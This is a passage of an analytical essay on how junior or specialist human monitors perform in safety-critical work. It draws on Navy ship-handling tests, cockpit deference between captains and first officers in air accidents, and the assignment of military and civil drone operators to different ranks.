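*Navy Readiness* (2019), a GAO audit, reports that the Navy's reviews listed deficiencies in officers' training and experience among the causes. In 2003, the Navy had replaced a six-month course for new officers with software that they were supposed to work through on their first ship, which saved about $50 million a year. The Navy went back to classrooms and simulators from late 2010, but it had no measure of how the change had affected officers' performance. The GAO recommended one in 2010, and the Navy agreed but did not introduce it.

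### Testing 164 officers

Between January and March 2018, the Navy finally tested 164 of these officers, randomly selected from those who had recently qualified as officers of the deck. *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019) reports that they came from 61 ships. Each officer handled a ship in a simulator while three inspectors from outside their chain of command watched. The inspectors had no concerns about 27 officers, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29.

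Of these 164 officers, about 16 per cent did well, 66 per cent had some problems and 18 per cent had serious ones. Those with serious problems had broken basic rules of ship-driving, and officials at the school that ran the tests told GAO that these officers probably should not have been qualified. If the sample was representative, about 12 to 24 per cent of all such officers had serious problems.

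Navy Times (2018) reports that many struggled to act decisively when a collision was imminent. Stars and Stripes reports that many could not demonstrate critical thinking and decision-making in dangerous situations. So they had trouble with diagnosis and intervention as well as with keeping a lookout.

Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who ordered the tests, pointed out that they covered the Navy's most junior qualified officers. Ship commanders had tried to send their most experienced officers, but he refused, The Washington Times (2018) reported. More experienced officers would presumably have done better, but it was reasonable to test the junior ones because they were already allowed to take charge of a watch.

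The results show that many officers were not competent. Nobody gave the same test to experienced enlisted navigators or helmsmen, so we can't tell from them whether another tier would have been better.

### Three times as many hours

The Navy decided to train its existing lower tier. It planned to spend more than $467 million by 2025 on new courses and simulator centres, and to triple the required hours of ship-driving training early in an officer's career.

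| Course | Before the collisions | Mid-2019 | Planned for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic course | 113 | 126 | 126 |
| New course before first ship | none | 158 | 241 |
| New course after first ship | none | none | 102 |
| Advanced course | 61 | 77 | 66 |
| Total hours | 174 | 361 | 535 |

There was some early evidence that this would work. Eighteen students with no experience at sea took a trial version of the new course in 2018, then the inspectors' test. In some cases they outperformed qualified officers who had spent more than a year at sea. But they took the test in a simulator, just after practising in simulators. It would be more useful to know how they did on a crowded sea lane a year later. Officers in most of the auditors' discussion groups said they had difficulty applying classroom and simulator training on board, partly because so much time passed before they used it.

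The Navy also cited its littoral combat ships, small warships whose rotating crews do most of their training ashore. It told GAO that for ten years officers trained this way had, in many cases, handled ships better than their colleagues.

By July 2019 the Navy had tested another 38 officers and found no improvement. Those officers had taken their basic course in 2017, before it changed, so their results do not measure the effect of the new courses. The first graduates of the new course would not finish their first sea assignment until 2022, and graduates of the expanded version not until 2024. The Navy nevertheless planned to stop the original test after 2021 and instead examine officers at the end of a course, which cannot measure how well they were driving ships before the course.

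The auditors objected that the Navy would lose its only comparison with 2018. They also doubted the replacement checks were rigorous enough, as Navy Times (2019) reported. The Navy agreed to their recommendation to keep testing officers regularly. Senior officials thought it might take 16 years or more to learn whether the training had produced better captains.

### Keeping people long enough to use their training

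A long training course is worthwhile only if its graduates stay. American nuclear sailors usually enlist for six years. If training takes 18 months, each sailor gives 4.5 years of qualified work, so a ship that needs ten qualified operators at all times requires about two new recruits a year. With three-year conscripts, who would give only 1.5 years each, it would require nearly seven a year.

The Soviet Navy's short courses were a sensible response to short service, though they kept conscripts at a low level. A conscript who trained for six months and spent another year on board gaining confidence had half of his three years left, and he also had to train his replacement. The highest grade of specialist took six to eight years to reach, so no conscript could reach it without re-enlisting. Western estimates of the re-enlistment rate were as low as 10 per cent in the 1977 report and 1 per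 cent in the 1985 report.

The Soviet Navy created a new warrant officer rank in the early 1970s to keep more of its skilled sailors, with better pay and a smarter uniform. It attracted too few good people. Warrant officers had little chance of promotion, and both officers and conscripts looked down on them. A skilled sailor could also earn more in industry, and the Navy's training made him more attractive to employers there.

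Time in post also does little to build competence without practice. Some American division officers told the auditors that they had qualified as officers of the deck without standing a watch at sea, because their captain had relied only on their classroom and simulator work. Others said that officers whose ships were in maintenance had few chances to stand watch at sea but still qualified. On ships with many junior officers, they had to share the available hours at the helm. The Navy has begun having officers record their experience in logbooks, but some filled them in poorly or not at all, and in 2019 the Navy had no specific plan for using the results.

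### Who is allowed to fail

Before 2018, the Navy let department heads on its ships retake the ship-handling test for command as often as they needed. A candidate who has a 30 per cent chance of passing each time and never improves has a 97 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. In 2018 the Navy limited candidates to three attempts, which reduces that chance to 66 per cent but still lets many weak candidates through. Five of the 256 department heads tested that year failed and could not advance, whereas the old rule would have let them keep trying.

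Almost everyone graduated from the Soviet warrant officer schools, according to the CIA. In one example, school officials encouraged cadets who failed the final examination to repeat it until they passed, and the records of those who never did were altered so that they graduated anyway. Some officers gave sailors the questions and answers before an inspection. They had reason to cheat, since a bad result could prevent a commander's promotion. One captain gave a flawless report to a warrant officer with five serious disciplinary offences in exchange for his agreement to re-enlist.

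American captains have a milder version of the same conflict. A captain decides when a junior officer is ready to take charge of a watch, but also needs enough qualified officers to fill the watches. Refusing to qualify someone leaves an immediate gap in the schedule, whereas a weak officer may stand watch for months before anything goes wrong. The Navy had written a common standard for the 2018 tests but did not give it to captains because it deferred to their judgement. Captains do know their ships and officers better than a visiting inspector does, but they could still use the common standard, and the Navy could send inspectors to retest a sample of the officers each captain passes.

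## When the monitor is junior to the person monitored

A junior monitor who passes a test like the US Navy's may still fail to prevent an accident if a superior is making the mistake. The junior has to mention the problem, the superior has to take the warning seriously, and one of them has to act. The RAF's sergeants had this difficulty with radar stations, as did shift technical advisors with reactor operators.

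Suppose a first officer notices 90 per cent of an airline captain's dangerous errors and mentions 70 per cent of those he notices, and the captain acts on 70 per cent of the warnings. Together they correct 44 per cent of the errors. If better training helped the first officer notice every error, they would correct 49 per cent. If he could instead correct the error himself whenever he would have spoken up, they would correct 63 per cent.

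Airline flights provide unusually good evidence on how rank affects monitoring. The captain outranks the first officer on every flight, but the two usually take turns flying and monitoring, so researchers can compare junior monitors with senior ones in the same job. Cockpit recorders also preserve what the pilots said.

### Thirty-seven accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. Its 1994 report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, covers all its major investigations of American airline flights between 1978 and 1990 in which it held the crew at least partly responsible. These involved 36 accidents and one lesser incident.

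The captain was flying and the first officer monitoring in 30 of the 37 cases (81 per cent). Captains fly only about half of all flights, so an accident of this kind was about four times as likely with the captain flying as with the first officer flying, though still very rare.

Captains usually steer the aircraft on the ground, often do the flying in bad weather, and sometimes take over in an emergency, even if the first officer was due to fly. When the NTSB removed 22 cases in which one of these circumstances might have applied, the captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If both pilots were equally likely to be flying, the chance of the captain flying in 13 or more would be about 0.4 per cent. The NTSB still drew no conclusion from the captains' share, and it had too few accidents with the first officer flying to compare how crews performed with each pilot at the controls.

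The investigators counted 302 errors, including 70 failures to notice or challenge a colleague's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 cases, or 84 per cent. This figure is not a failure rate for monitoring in general, because a flight on which the first officer catches the captain's error usually lands safely and never enters a collection of accidents. The NTSB considered the unchallenged error a cause of the accident in 53 of the 70 failures. In 19 cases, a crew member failed to challenge the last causal error, and catching that error was often the crew's final chance to avoid the accident.

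The investigators recorded that monitors failed to challenge 28 of 51 bad tactical decisions, such as continuing a poor approach, but only 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. A first officer can point out a missed switch without questioning the captain's judgement, but telling the captain to abandon a landing may sound like a challenge to his authority. It is also harder to know when to speak up about a tactical decision. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were failures to act. The captain could have acted at any time over several seconds or minutes, so the first officer could keep hoping that he was about to.

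The NTSB could not tell whether a monitor had missed an error or had noticed it and kept quiet, so deference is only one possible explanation. In 1995, an airliner hit trees while approaching Hartford, Connecticut. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, quotes the official finding that the first officer could have warned the captain sooner if he had been monitoring the instruments. More authority would not have helped him notice a problem on instruments he was not monitoring.

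In 7 of the 16 cases with suitable records, the pilots were also on their first flight together. The NTSB estimated that this was true of 2.8 to 10.5 per cent of flights at four airlines. A first officer who has just met the captain cannot predict how he will take criticism, although new crews may also coordinate badly for other reasons. Keeping the same two pilots together for longer might help without changing anyone's rank.

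### Captains at the controls since 2000

*Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) made the same comparison for 841 accidents and incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. The captain was flying in 71 per cent of them, and in 80 per cent of the 204 that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair.

They also checked whether captains fly half of all flights. Birds should hit an aircraft equally often whoever is flying, and the captain was flying in 14 of 30 collisions with birds and other animals. Thirty cases are too few to show that the share is exactly half, but they make it unlikely that captains fly more than about two-thirds of flights.

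Because the records have gaps, Becker and Ayton could identify the flying pilot in only 37 per cent of the relevant events, and they counted the captain as flying whenever both pilots were moving the controls. Even if the first officer is counted as flying in every event where the captain took over or joined in, the captain's share is still 58 per cent. Becker and Ayton also cite a review in which 16 of 18 studies found that some measure of performance depended on which pilot was flying. One of the two exceptions, a study of 50 major American accidents from 1991 to 2010, found no link.

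Captains may do worse at the controls partly because flying uses attention they need for making decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a 2010 study in which captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge errors by the monitoring pilot, perhaps because whoever is flying is too busy to check a colleague. First officers also tend to have less experience, so they may not recognise a captain's mistake.

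Behrend and Dehais came closer to isolating the effect of authority in a 2020 simulator study that Becker and Ayton describe. They gave 62 airline pilots a landing with a tailwind so strong that company rules required them to abandon the approach, and only about half did. Rank made no significant difference among the pilots who were flying, but among those who were monitoring, captains were more likely than first officers to abandon the approach. First officers apparently knew the limit well enough to apply it when they were flying, so their reluctance as monitors probably had more to do with authority than with knowledge.

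The share of accidents and incidents that happened with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020, although airlines were training crews to work together better. Becker and Ayton conclude that the training has not solved the problem. But a rising share does not mean that more such accidents happened. Fatal accidents have become much rarer over the decades, and the training could have helped whichever pilot was flying, but helped more when it was the first officer.

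### Letting the first officer fly the approach

Some airlines have the senior pilot monitor the most difficult part of the flight. In a *monitored approach*, the first officer flies the descent by instruments while the captain monitors it and, near the ground, looks for the runway. If the captain can see the runway at a set height, often about 200 feet in poor weather, he takes the controls and lands. If he cannot, the first officer abandons the landing and climbs away. Becker and Ayton report that by 1992 at least one major European airline required the first officer to fly from the start of the descent to this height, even if the captain had been flying until then.

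The procedure relieves the captain of flying while he decides whether to land. Nobody has to persuade him to give up a landing, because the first officer will climb away unless the captain takes over. In 10 of the NTSB's 37 cases, a captain continued an approach he should have abandoned.

The evidence for monitored approaches is indirect. Neither the NTSB nor Becker and Ayton compared airlines that used them with airlines that did not. Fewer accidents happened when the first officer was flying, but on most of those flights the same pilot would have flown the approach and landed, with no planned change of control near the ground.

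The most obvious objection is that control changes hands close to the ground. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute reaches the ground about 17 seconds after passing 200 feet, so a captain who takes over there has little time to get used to the controls. He does already know the state of the aircraft, unlike Bainbridge's operator who must suddenly step in. Unplanned handovers can go wrong. In three of the NTSB's cases the captain took over during the emergency, and in all three, errors after the change helped to cause the accident. Becker and Ayton found 22 events in which the pilots moved their controls in opposite directions. A handover that both pilots rehearse and expect should cause less confusion.

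The other objection is that some pilots might get too little practice. Becker and Ayton warn that captains who never flew might lose their skill. In a monitored approach the captain still lands, but the first officer, who may later become a captain, gets little landing practice. The pilots could swap jobs on alternate flights, but then the first officer would monitor the captain on half of the approaches.

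Becker and Ayton suggest training both pilots to captain's standard and alternating command as well as flying, so that whoever is monitoring is always in charge and both pilots practise both jobs. Airlines would have to give every first officer a captain's training in leadership and decision-making, and neither pilot would be clearly senior.

Some researchers have recommended that captains under pressure hand over the flying so that they can monitor, but current practice is often the opposite. Some airlines and authorities require the captain to fly in certain poor weather or at difficult airports such as Funchal. In the events that Becker and Ayton studied, pilots announced a change of control 55 times, and in 52 of these the captain took over from the first officer. These figures show that captains rarely hand over the flying under pressure, but not that taking over made matters worse,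 since captains may take over because the flight is already going badly.

A senior monitor has enough authority to intervene but can also miss things. In 2019, the first officer of an Atlas Air cargo flight accidentally triggered the mode for abandoning a landing, panicked and pushed the nose down. AVweb's *Yeah, The Guy In The Other Seat Can Kill You* reports that he had a long record of poor performance in training, that the captain had let an earlier mistake with the flaps pass, and that a radio call had distracted the captain just before the dive. Aviation Week's *In An Emergency, Trust But Verify, Part 3* describes another accident, in which a captain accepted, without checking, his first officer's mistaken view of which engine had failed. The captain told investigators that the first officer "never makes a mistake".

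### What crews said before they crashed

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) tested the common assumption that accidents happen because juniors are afraid to speak. They used transcripts of cockpit recordings and radio calls from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. They read 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers and marked each one that raised a hazard, then checked the next three remarks to see whether colleagues acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it.

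Somebody in the crew mentioned a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and such remarks made up about 14 per cent of the average transcript. The count includes captains' own remarks and mild observations, so a junior did not necessarily give a clear warning in each of those 170 accidents.

Crew members usually responded favourably to concerns, but less so when juniors raised them than when captains did. In 33 accidents, colleagues repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns, up to 33 times in one case. On Kalitta flight 808, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed. The rest of the crew were looking for a light to help them find the runway, and the captain responded by asking where the light was. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

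Juniors also spoke up less in crews that listened badly, which suggests that they may be less likely to warn a captain who has dismissed an earlier warning. However, differences in listening accounted for only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in how much juniors spoke up.

Agreement without action also counted as good listening. On an air force flight, the co-pilot remarked that there were a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew did not react in time, and 24 people died. In other cases, a good response would not have been enough. The first officer of SAS flight 751 repeatedly reported engine trouble, and the crew took him seriously, but the engines had ingested ice and the pilots could not repair them in the air.

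Noort and colleagues looked only at accidents, so they could not count the warnings that prevented one. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) examined 412 incidents and found that teams who listened well recovered a better understanding of their situation and had less severe incidents. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) similarly argue that discussing a concern helps a flight crew agree on what is happening. Good listening probably helps, but crews may also listen better when the problem is less urgent, and those incidents would be less severe anyway.

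### Changing the rules instead of the ranks

Airlines have mostly kept the captain in charge and tried to make it easier for the first officer to intervene. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Investigators found that one captain had suppressed serious concerns raised by his crew. This and similar accidents led airlines to develop *crew resource management* (CRM), training that teaches juniors to speak up and captains to listen. It became mandatory for airline pilots in 1995.

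Required callouts make speaking up a matter of procedure. An airline sets limits on speed and rate of descent at particular heights, and the monitoring pilot must report any breach. If the limit is 1,000 feet a minute and the aircraft is descending at 1,400, the first officer only has to read out a number, without telling the captain that the captain's judgement is poor. This should make it easier to challenge the kind of bad decisions that first officers in the NTSB's cases so often let pass.

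Callouts alone are not enough. The NTSB found that missed callouts were among the most common procedural errors, typically during approach and landing. In two accidents, the captain also continued past more than one height at which he should have abandoned the landing. Airlines therefore need a rule for when the captain does not respond. FAA guidance, for example, allows the first officer to take over after two unanswered calls. With such a rule, the first officer does not have to decide whether the captain is distracted, stubborn or ill.

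First officers also need to practice using such a rule. According to Becker and Ayton, the FAA's 2022 guidance calls for training pilots of every rank to take over when they are monitoring and to respond properly when a colleague takes over from them. The guidance is advisory and addressed to American operators. At the time of their paper, European rules required practical takeover training only for captains who train others.

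In 1994 the NTSB proposed a simulator exercise in which the flying pilot would deliberately make a mistake for the monitoring pilot to catch. If the first officer said nothing, an instructor could ask afterwards whether they had noticed the error, which often cannot be determined from accident records. The agency accepted that pilots might pick up bad habits by making mistakes on purpose, but thought the exercise worth the risk. It also wanted new first officers to practise monitoring before they started the job, because more than half of the first officers in the accidents it studied were in their first year and might not yet have had their airline's regular CRM training.

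The evidence that crew resource management (CRM) works is mixed. Noort and colleagues found that crews listened better after about 1981, when airlines began to introduce it, but raised fewer concerns. Both changes appeared only among airlines from countries where people are less accepting of inequalities in power. The drop in concerns could mean that the training failed, or that trained crews prevented the accidents in which somebody noticed the danger in time, leaving mostly accidents that nobody foresaw. Airlines introduced CRM at different times, and aircraft changed too, so the comparison cannot establish whether CRM works.

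One lecture is probably not enough. The NTSB cites NASA and FAA research in which pilots' attitudes improved after a first course but tended to return to their old level without further training.

### Three ways to make a warning count

An organisation can put a senior person in the monitoring role, give the junior monitor power to stop the operation, or use a monitor outside the chain of command. The choice depends on why warnings fail.

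A senior monitor is most useful when people understand the danger but ignore juniors who mention it. A first officer will usually obey a captain who tells him to climb. But the organisation must be able to spare a senior person from operating the system, and let that person practise often enough to stay competent at it.

Giving a junior the power to stop an operation is most useful when the junior recognises the danger and stopping is cheap and safe. Abandoning a landing usually takes several minutes and some extra fuel, so an airline can tolerate many unnecessary stops to prevent one crash. A chemical plant owner who would lose £200,000 on every dumped batch might reasonably want a second opinion first. Stopping can also be dangerous. Once an airliner has passed a certain speed on its take-off run, it may not have enough runway left to brake, so an airline has to specify when and how the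 first officer may stop the take-off.

It is hard to tell how often first officers use this power. Becker and Ayton found 55 announced changes of control, of which only three were from the captain to the first officer. But an accident database may have no record of a first officer who took over and prevented an accident.

A monitor outside the chain of command does not depend on the captain for a good report or a pleasant working week. An air traffic controller can tell a captain that the aircraft is too low without risking either, but cannot fly the aircraft. An outsider may also know less about what the crew is trying to do, and has little time to find out in the last 17 seconds before landing. Outside monitors are better placed to look for patterns over many flights. An analyst who reviews an airline's flight data can identify a captain who regularly continues bad approaches, a pattern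 that a first officer flying with that captain for the first time cannot see.

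## Giving the duty to a lower or specialist rank

An airline that wants a captain to monitor an approach already has one on board, but most organisations would have to take senior people away from other work, and those people may not want to move. The US Air Force had this problem with its drones. Until 2010 it assigned only pilots of crewed aircraft to fly them, and most of those pilots expected to return to crewed aircraft afterwards. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) reports that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots rose from 1,366 to 2,404 between 2013 and 2018, while its requirement for fighter pilots stayed just under 4,000.

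Commanders could choose which pilots to give up. Air Force officials told GAO that commanders had generally sent less competitive pilots, who also tended to have done worse on flight-safety evaluations than those who stayed. The Air Force had reserved the job for a high tier, but the commanders' choices filled it with some of that tier's weaker members.

Pilots are also expensive to train. Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, put the cost at $1 million each, before any training on a particular drone. Enlisted operators of the Shadow, a small surveillance drone, started with no flying experience and trained for ten weeks, at a cost of about $347,000. Drone crews spend long periods waiting while the aircraft travels or circles, and they cannot feel it move, so they don't use many of a pilot's costly skills.

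### Officers who fly only drones

The Air Force first responded in 2010 by creating a separate career for officers trained only on drones. By September 2018, 83 per cent of its drone pilots held the job permanently, up from 58 per cent in December 2013. Between 2006 and 2012, drone pilots were usually promoted less often than other pilots, but from 2013 their rates were generally similar. In 2014, for example, 29 of 31 eligible captains became majors. Officials said the new career had produced stronger candidates. Drone pilots still seemed less likely to reach colonel, but fewer than ten a year were eligible, so one or two decisions could change the rate greatly.

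A specialist job therefore need not prevent promotion. The promotion figures do not show that specialists are better monitors, because promotion boards also consider leadership and education.

### Enlisted pilots on the Global Hawk

On 17 December 2015, the Air Force announced that it would train enlisted airmen to pilot one type of drone, the RQ-4 Global Hawk. It had not had an enlisted pilot since 1961. Enlisted airmen already operated the cameras and other sensors on its drones and helped the pilot monitor the aircraft, so they were doing much of the detecting. The new pilots would also take over the officer's job of flying the aircraft.

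The Global Hawk carried no weapons and mostly flew itself. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, explains that planners programmed the whole flight in advance, including take-off and landing. In the air, the crew had only to monitor the aircraft and operate its sensors. The plan took three to five weeks to write and check, and mistakes in it were hard to spot. On one flight, a software fault had set the taxi speed to 155 knots. The crew did not know this when they told the aircraft to taxi after landing, and it ran off the runway at a turn. Crews also received status reports in hexadecimal, a computer notation, and the reports did not show trends, so they would have been as hard for an officer to read as for a sergeant.

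Applicants took the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test and a computer test of basic aviation skills, both of which the service also used to choose officers for pilot training. In March 2017 the Air Force picked 30 of 185 applicants, according to Air Education and Training Command's *EPIC accomplishment for Air Force's newest pilots*. One of the first graduates had served for 17 years. These pilots were lower in rank, but they were experienced and had passed a demanding selection.

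The enlisted students trained beside officers for almost a year. They flew solo in a light aircraft in Colorado, then took courses in instrument flying and drone operation in Texas. The first three graduated in May 2017 in a class of 20, and one was among its two distinguished graduates. The commander of the training squadron said there was no difference between officers and enlisted students from a training standpoint. The three then went to California for advanced training on the Global Hawk.

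The Air Force aimed to train 100 enlisted pilots by 2020 but was about 25 short in late 2021, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force previews plan to phase out enlisted drone pilots*. That August, JoAnne Bass, the service's most senior enlisted member, had said the Air Force might expand the programme. On 29 November, she and General Charles Brown, the chief of staff, sent the pilots a plan to wind it down. The Air Force was asking Congress to let it retire 24 of its 31 Global Hawk drones, which military officials thought were vulnerable to missiles and replaceable by satellites. The pilots could apply to become officers, move to another enlisted flying job, return to their old careers, or retrain.

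The move went badly. Air Force Times reported in 2022 that many of the 74 pilots waited eight months before anyone asked which jobs they wanted, then learned they were too senior for most of the nearly 60 careers on offer. Becoming an officer required a college degree, and selection boards rejected some pilots who met the criteria. Bass said this was not what she and Brown had intended, and promised each pilot would get the original choices. By then the Air Force had ten Global Hawks left and planned to retire them in 2027.

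None of these reasons for ending the programme concerned how well the enlisted pilots did the job. The pilots wrote that they had carried out their tasks "without flaw", but they were asking for better treatment and gave no figures. Their good results in training are more useful evidence, though they come from only three graduates.

The programme could have provided an unusually fair comparison, because officers and enlisted pilots had the same training and flew the same aircraft on the same missions. But accidents would have been too rare to settle the question. If 75 pilots each flew 400 hours a year for four years, and pilots caused one serious accident in every 100,000 hours, the group would cause 1.2 accidents on average and have a 30 per cent chance of causing none. At twice that accident rate, the chance of causing none would still be 9 per cent. As with the shift technical advisors,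 staged faults in a simulator would have given an answer much sooner.

How the programme ended also matters for recruiting specialists. The Air Force had tied these pilots' new careers to one type of aircraft, and four years after the first pilots graduated, it was already trying to retire most of that fleet. The officers who flew only drones could move to other types.

### Accidents in different services

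Before 2017, the main evidence on officers and enlisted operators came from differences between the services. The Air Force used trained pilots, while the Army, Navy and Marine Corps generally used enlisted people who were not pilots. Williams collected accident records from all four services and counted the accidents in which human factors played a part.

| Drone | Usual operators | Accidents | Involving human factors | How it landed |
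|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Army, enlisted | 32 | 15 (47%) | By remote control from beside the runway |
| Shadow | Army, enlisted | 24 | 5 (21%) | Automatically |
| Pioneer | Navy and Marines, enlisted | 239 | 68 (28%) | By remote control, with the drone in sight |
| Predator | Air Force, pilots | 12 | 8 (67%) | By a pilot watching a camera picture |
| Global Hawk | Air Force, pilots | 3 | 1 (33%) | Automatically |

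Williams refused to combine these figures because the drones' controls were so different. For example, the Army's Hunter and Shadow both usually had enlisted operators, yet human factors appeared more than twice as often in the Hunter's accidents. A soldier beside the runway landed the Hunter with a controller like a hobbyist's, and left and right were reversed when the aircraft flew towards him. Errors by these soldiers during take-off or landing contributed to ten of the 15 human-factors accidents. Excluding those ten, human factors played a part in five of the remaining 22 accidents, or 23 per cent, almost the same as for the Shadow.

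The Shadow's operators avoided those errors because it used a launcher and an automatic landing system, but the landing system was involved in six of the 24 accidents. The Army had replaced some operator errors with machine failures, which Williams counted separately.

A larger Air Force study, *U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps* (2005), covered 221 accidents across all the services from 1994 to 2003. According to Aviation Today, it found human factors in 133 (60 per cent). The figure for Williams's five drones combined is 31 per cent, and a 2003 Defense Department study attributed 17 per cent to human error. The studies counted different accidents and used different definitions. For example, Williams put maintenance mistakes in their own category, while the Air Force used a classification that also covers failures in supervision and management.

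Even for the Predator alone, the figures for human error vary widely. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) reports that human error accounted for 36 per cent of the Predators lost in accidents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist who assisted the Air Force's research laboratory, put the figure at 83 per cent for recent accidents. Equipment had been the main problem between 1997 and 2006.

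The crews' share of accidents can rise simply because the equipment has improved. If crews cause 20 accidents and equipment causes 40, the crews' share is 33 per cent. If engineers then reduce the equipment accidents to four, the crews' share becomes 83 per cent, although the crews cause no more accidents than before. Better equipment can explain at most part of the rise for the Predator, because Nullmeyer said its accident rate was also rising, mostly through human error.

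Feltman (2020), in *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents*, examined 288 later Army accidents, from 2010 to 2015, and found that about 24 per cent were due to errors by air or ground crews, compared with Nullmeyer's 83 per cent for the Predator. This difference does not show that enlisted operators are safer than pilots, because the aircraft differed too.

### Did trained pilots do worse?

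Pagan and colleagues, citing Williams, write that drones flown by trained pilots, such as the Predator, have had significantly more human-factors accidents than drones flown by enlisted operators, such as the Shadow. They suggest that pilots may carry over habits that suit ordinary aircraft but not drones. Pilots learn to notice sounds, movement and things at the edge of vision, but a drone's control station provides few of these cues.

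If human factors were equally common in both drones' accidents, a gap as large as the one between 67 and 21 per cent would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. But these figures are shares of accidents, not accidents per hour flown, so pilots could have a higher share involving human factors and still crash less often.

The two sets of accidents also differed in severity. Williams could obtain only the most serious class of Air Force accidents, which generally meant at least $1 million in damage or the loss of the aircraft, while the Army's records included much smaller ones. If crew errors tend to destroy aircraft while many equipment faults cause only minor damage, a list of the worst accidents will make crews look more dangerous than a fuller list would.

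The Predator was also easy to mishandle. Its pilot had to go through four menus to switch off the autopilot, which took about seven seconds. The keystrokes that controlled the lights were almost the same as those that stopped the engine, and one pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's working memory during a flight. Procedural errors played a part in six of the eight human-factors accidents, and an enlisted operator using the same keyboard might well have made them too.

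Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, traced most of the 95 Predator accidents and lesser incidents they examined to organisational factors and the technology the crews used. Taranto, in *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, concluded that the Air Force should base its requirements for drone crews on the control station they use, not on the type of aircraft. The Air Force had also assigned weaker pilots to drones, so the Predator's record is a poor guide to how stronger pilots would have performed.

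Direct comparisons of operators are more useful. The 2005 study found that skill-based errors, mostly in following procedures, caused a higher share of accidents among Air Force crews. Experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators without flight training, and accidents involving poor teamwork were equally frequent in all the services. The study also cited evidence that experienced pilots were not significantly better than less experienced ones at basic drone tasks in a simulator. Pagan and colleagues describe another experiment in which video game players did at least as well as pilots on several tasks, including a simulated Predator landing.

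Flying experience therefore seems to add little to basic drone handling. The evidence does not show that it makes people worse at the job, but a short simulated task cannot show how pilots would cope with an emergency after ten quiet hours. Pilots also have most of the qualities drone operators need. In expert ratings compared by Pagan and colleagues, 38 of the 42 qualities that mattered for drones also mattered for flying ordinary aircraft. The experts rated dependability highest for drone operators, and considered depth perception and hand-eye coordination important only for pilots. These ratings were opinions about what the jobs require and did not measure performance.

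Low-ranking operators can still lack authority. In three of the Army accidents that Williams studied, other people overrode the operator controlling the aircraft. He found no such cases among the Predator accidents. He does not give the ranks of the people who interfered, and the numbers are small, but enlisted operators may need an explicit rule that nobody else can override their decisions.

### Warrant officers for the MQ-25

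In December 2020, the US Navy created a new type of warrant officer to operate the MQ-25 Stingray, a carrier-based drone that refuels other aircraft. Warrant officers rank between enlisted sailors and commissioned officers, and in the Navy they are usually experienced enlisted sailors who have become technical experts. The Navy expected the new ones to be much younger, mostly between 19 and 25, and planned to train them specifically for this job. It planned to have about 450 of them within six to ten years.

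The Navy had previously relied on pilots for its larger drones. Pagan and colleagues report that it used helicopter pilots for the Fire Scout and planned to use patrol-aircraft pilots for the Triton. They also found that the Navy had not checked whether this practice, or its use of enlisted operators on smaller drones, matched the abilities the work requires. A warrant officer can spend a whole career as an operator without having to compete for command, and using one does not take a pilot away from other flying. Warrant officers also have more standing than enlisted operators, although they are still junior to the pilots who come to refuel, who are commissioned officers.

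The Navy made this choice while the MQ-25 was still in development, so it had to predict what the operators would need to do. It also risks repeating the Air Force's mistake if it trains people for one aircraft and later retires that aircraft. Letting them qualify on other drones could reduce that risk. The Navy would also need to offer its specialists better prospects than the Soviet Navy gave its warrant officers.

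### Company roles instead of a pilot's certificate

Civil aviation may soon go further and stop requiring a certified pilot for some drone flights. Under current American rules, Part 107, a certified remote pilot is responsible for each commercial flight. The pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in sight throughout, unless the FAA grants a waiver (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. These would cover uses such as package delivery, farming and infrastructure inspection, but not carrying passengers (DLA Piper, 2025).

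The proposal would make the company responsible and give its staff two main roles. An operations supervisor would be in charge of the safety of all the company's flights and make sure staff were qualified. A flight coordinator would oversee particular flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA saw less need for traditional flying skills because the drones would fly largely automatically and staff would use simplified controls.

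Even if drones became easy to fly, monitoring would remain difficult because a flight coordinator cannot look out of the window for other aircraft. Avoiding a collision would therefore depend heavily on the drone's equipment and on which aircraft has to give way. According to DroneXL (2026), the right-of-way provision became the most disputed part of the proposal because it would reverse a basic rule about which aircraft yields when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet at low altitude.

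The FAA missed President Trump's deadline of 1 February 2026 for the rules and reopened the public comment period twice. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final version on 10 July to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules for the White House. The text was not yet public in mid-July, so the staff roles may differ from those in the proposal. AirData, which sells software to drone operators, notes that the review can take up to 90 days. It expects publication in late 2026 or in 2027, with full implementation about a year later.

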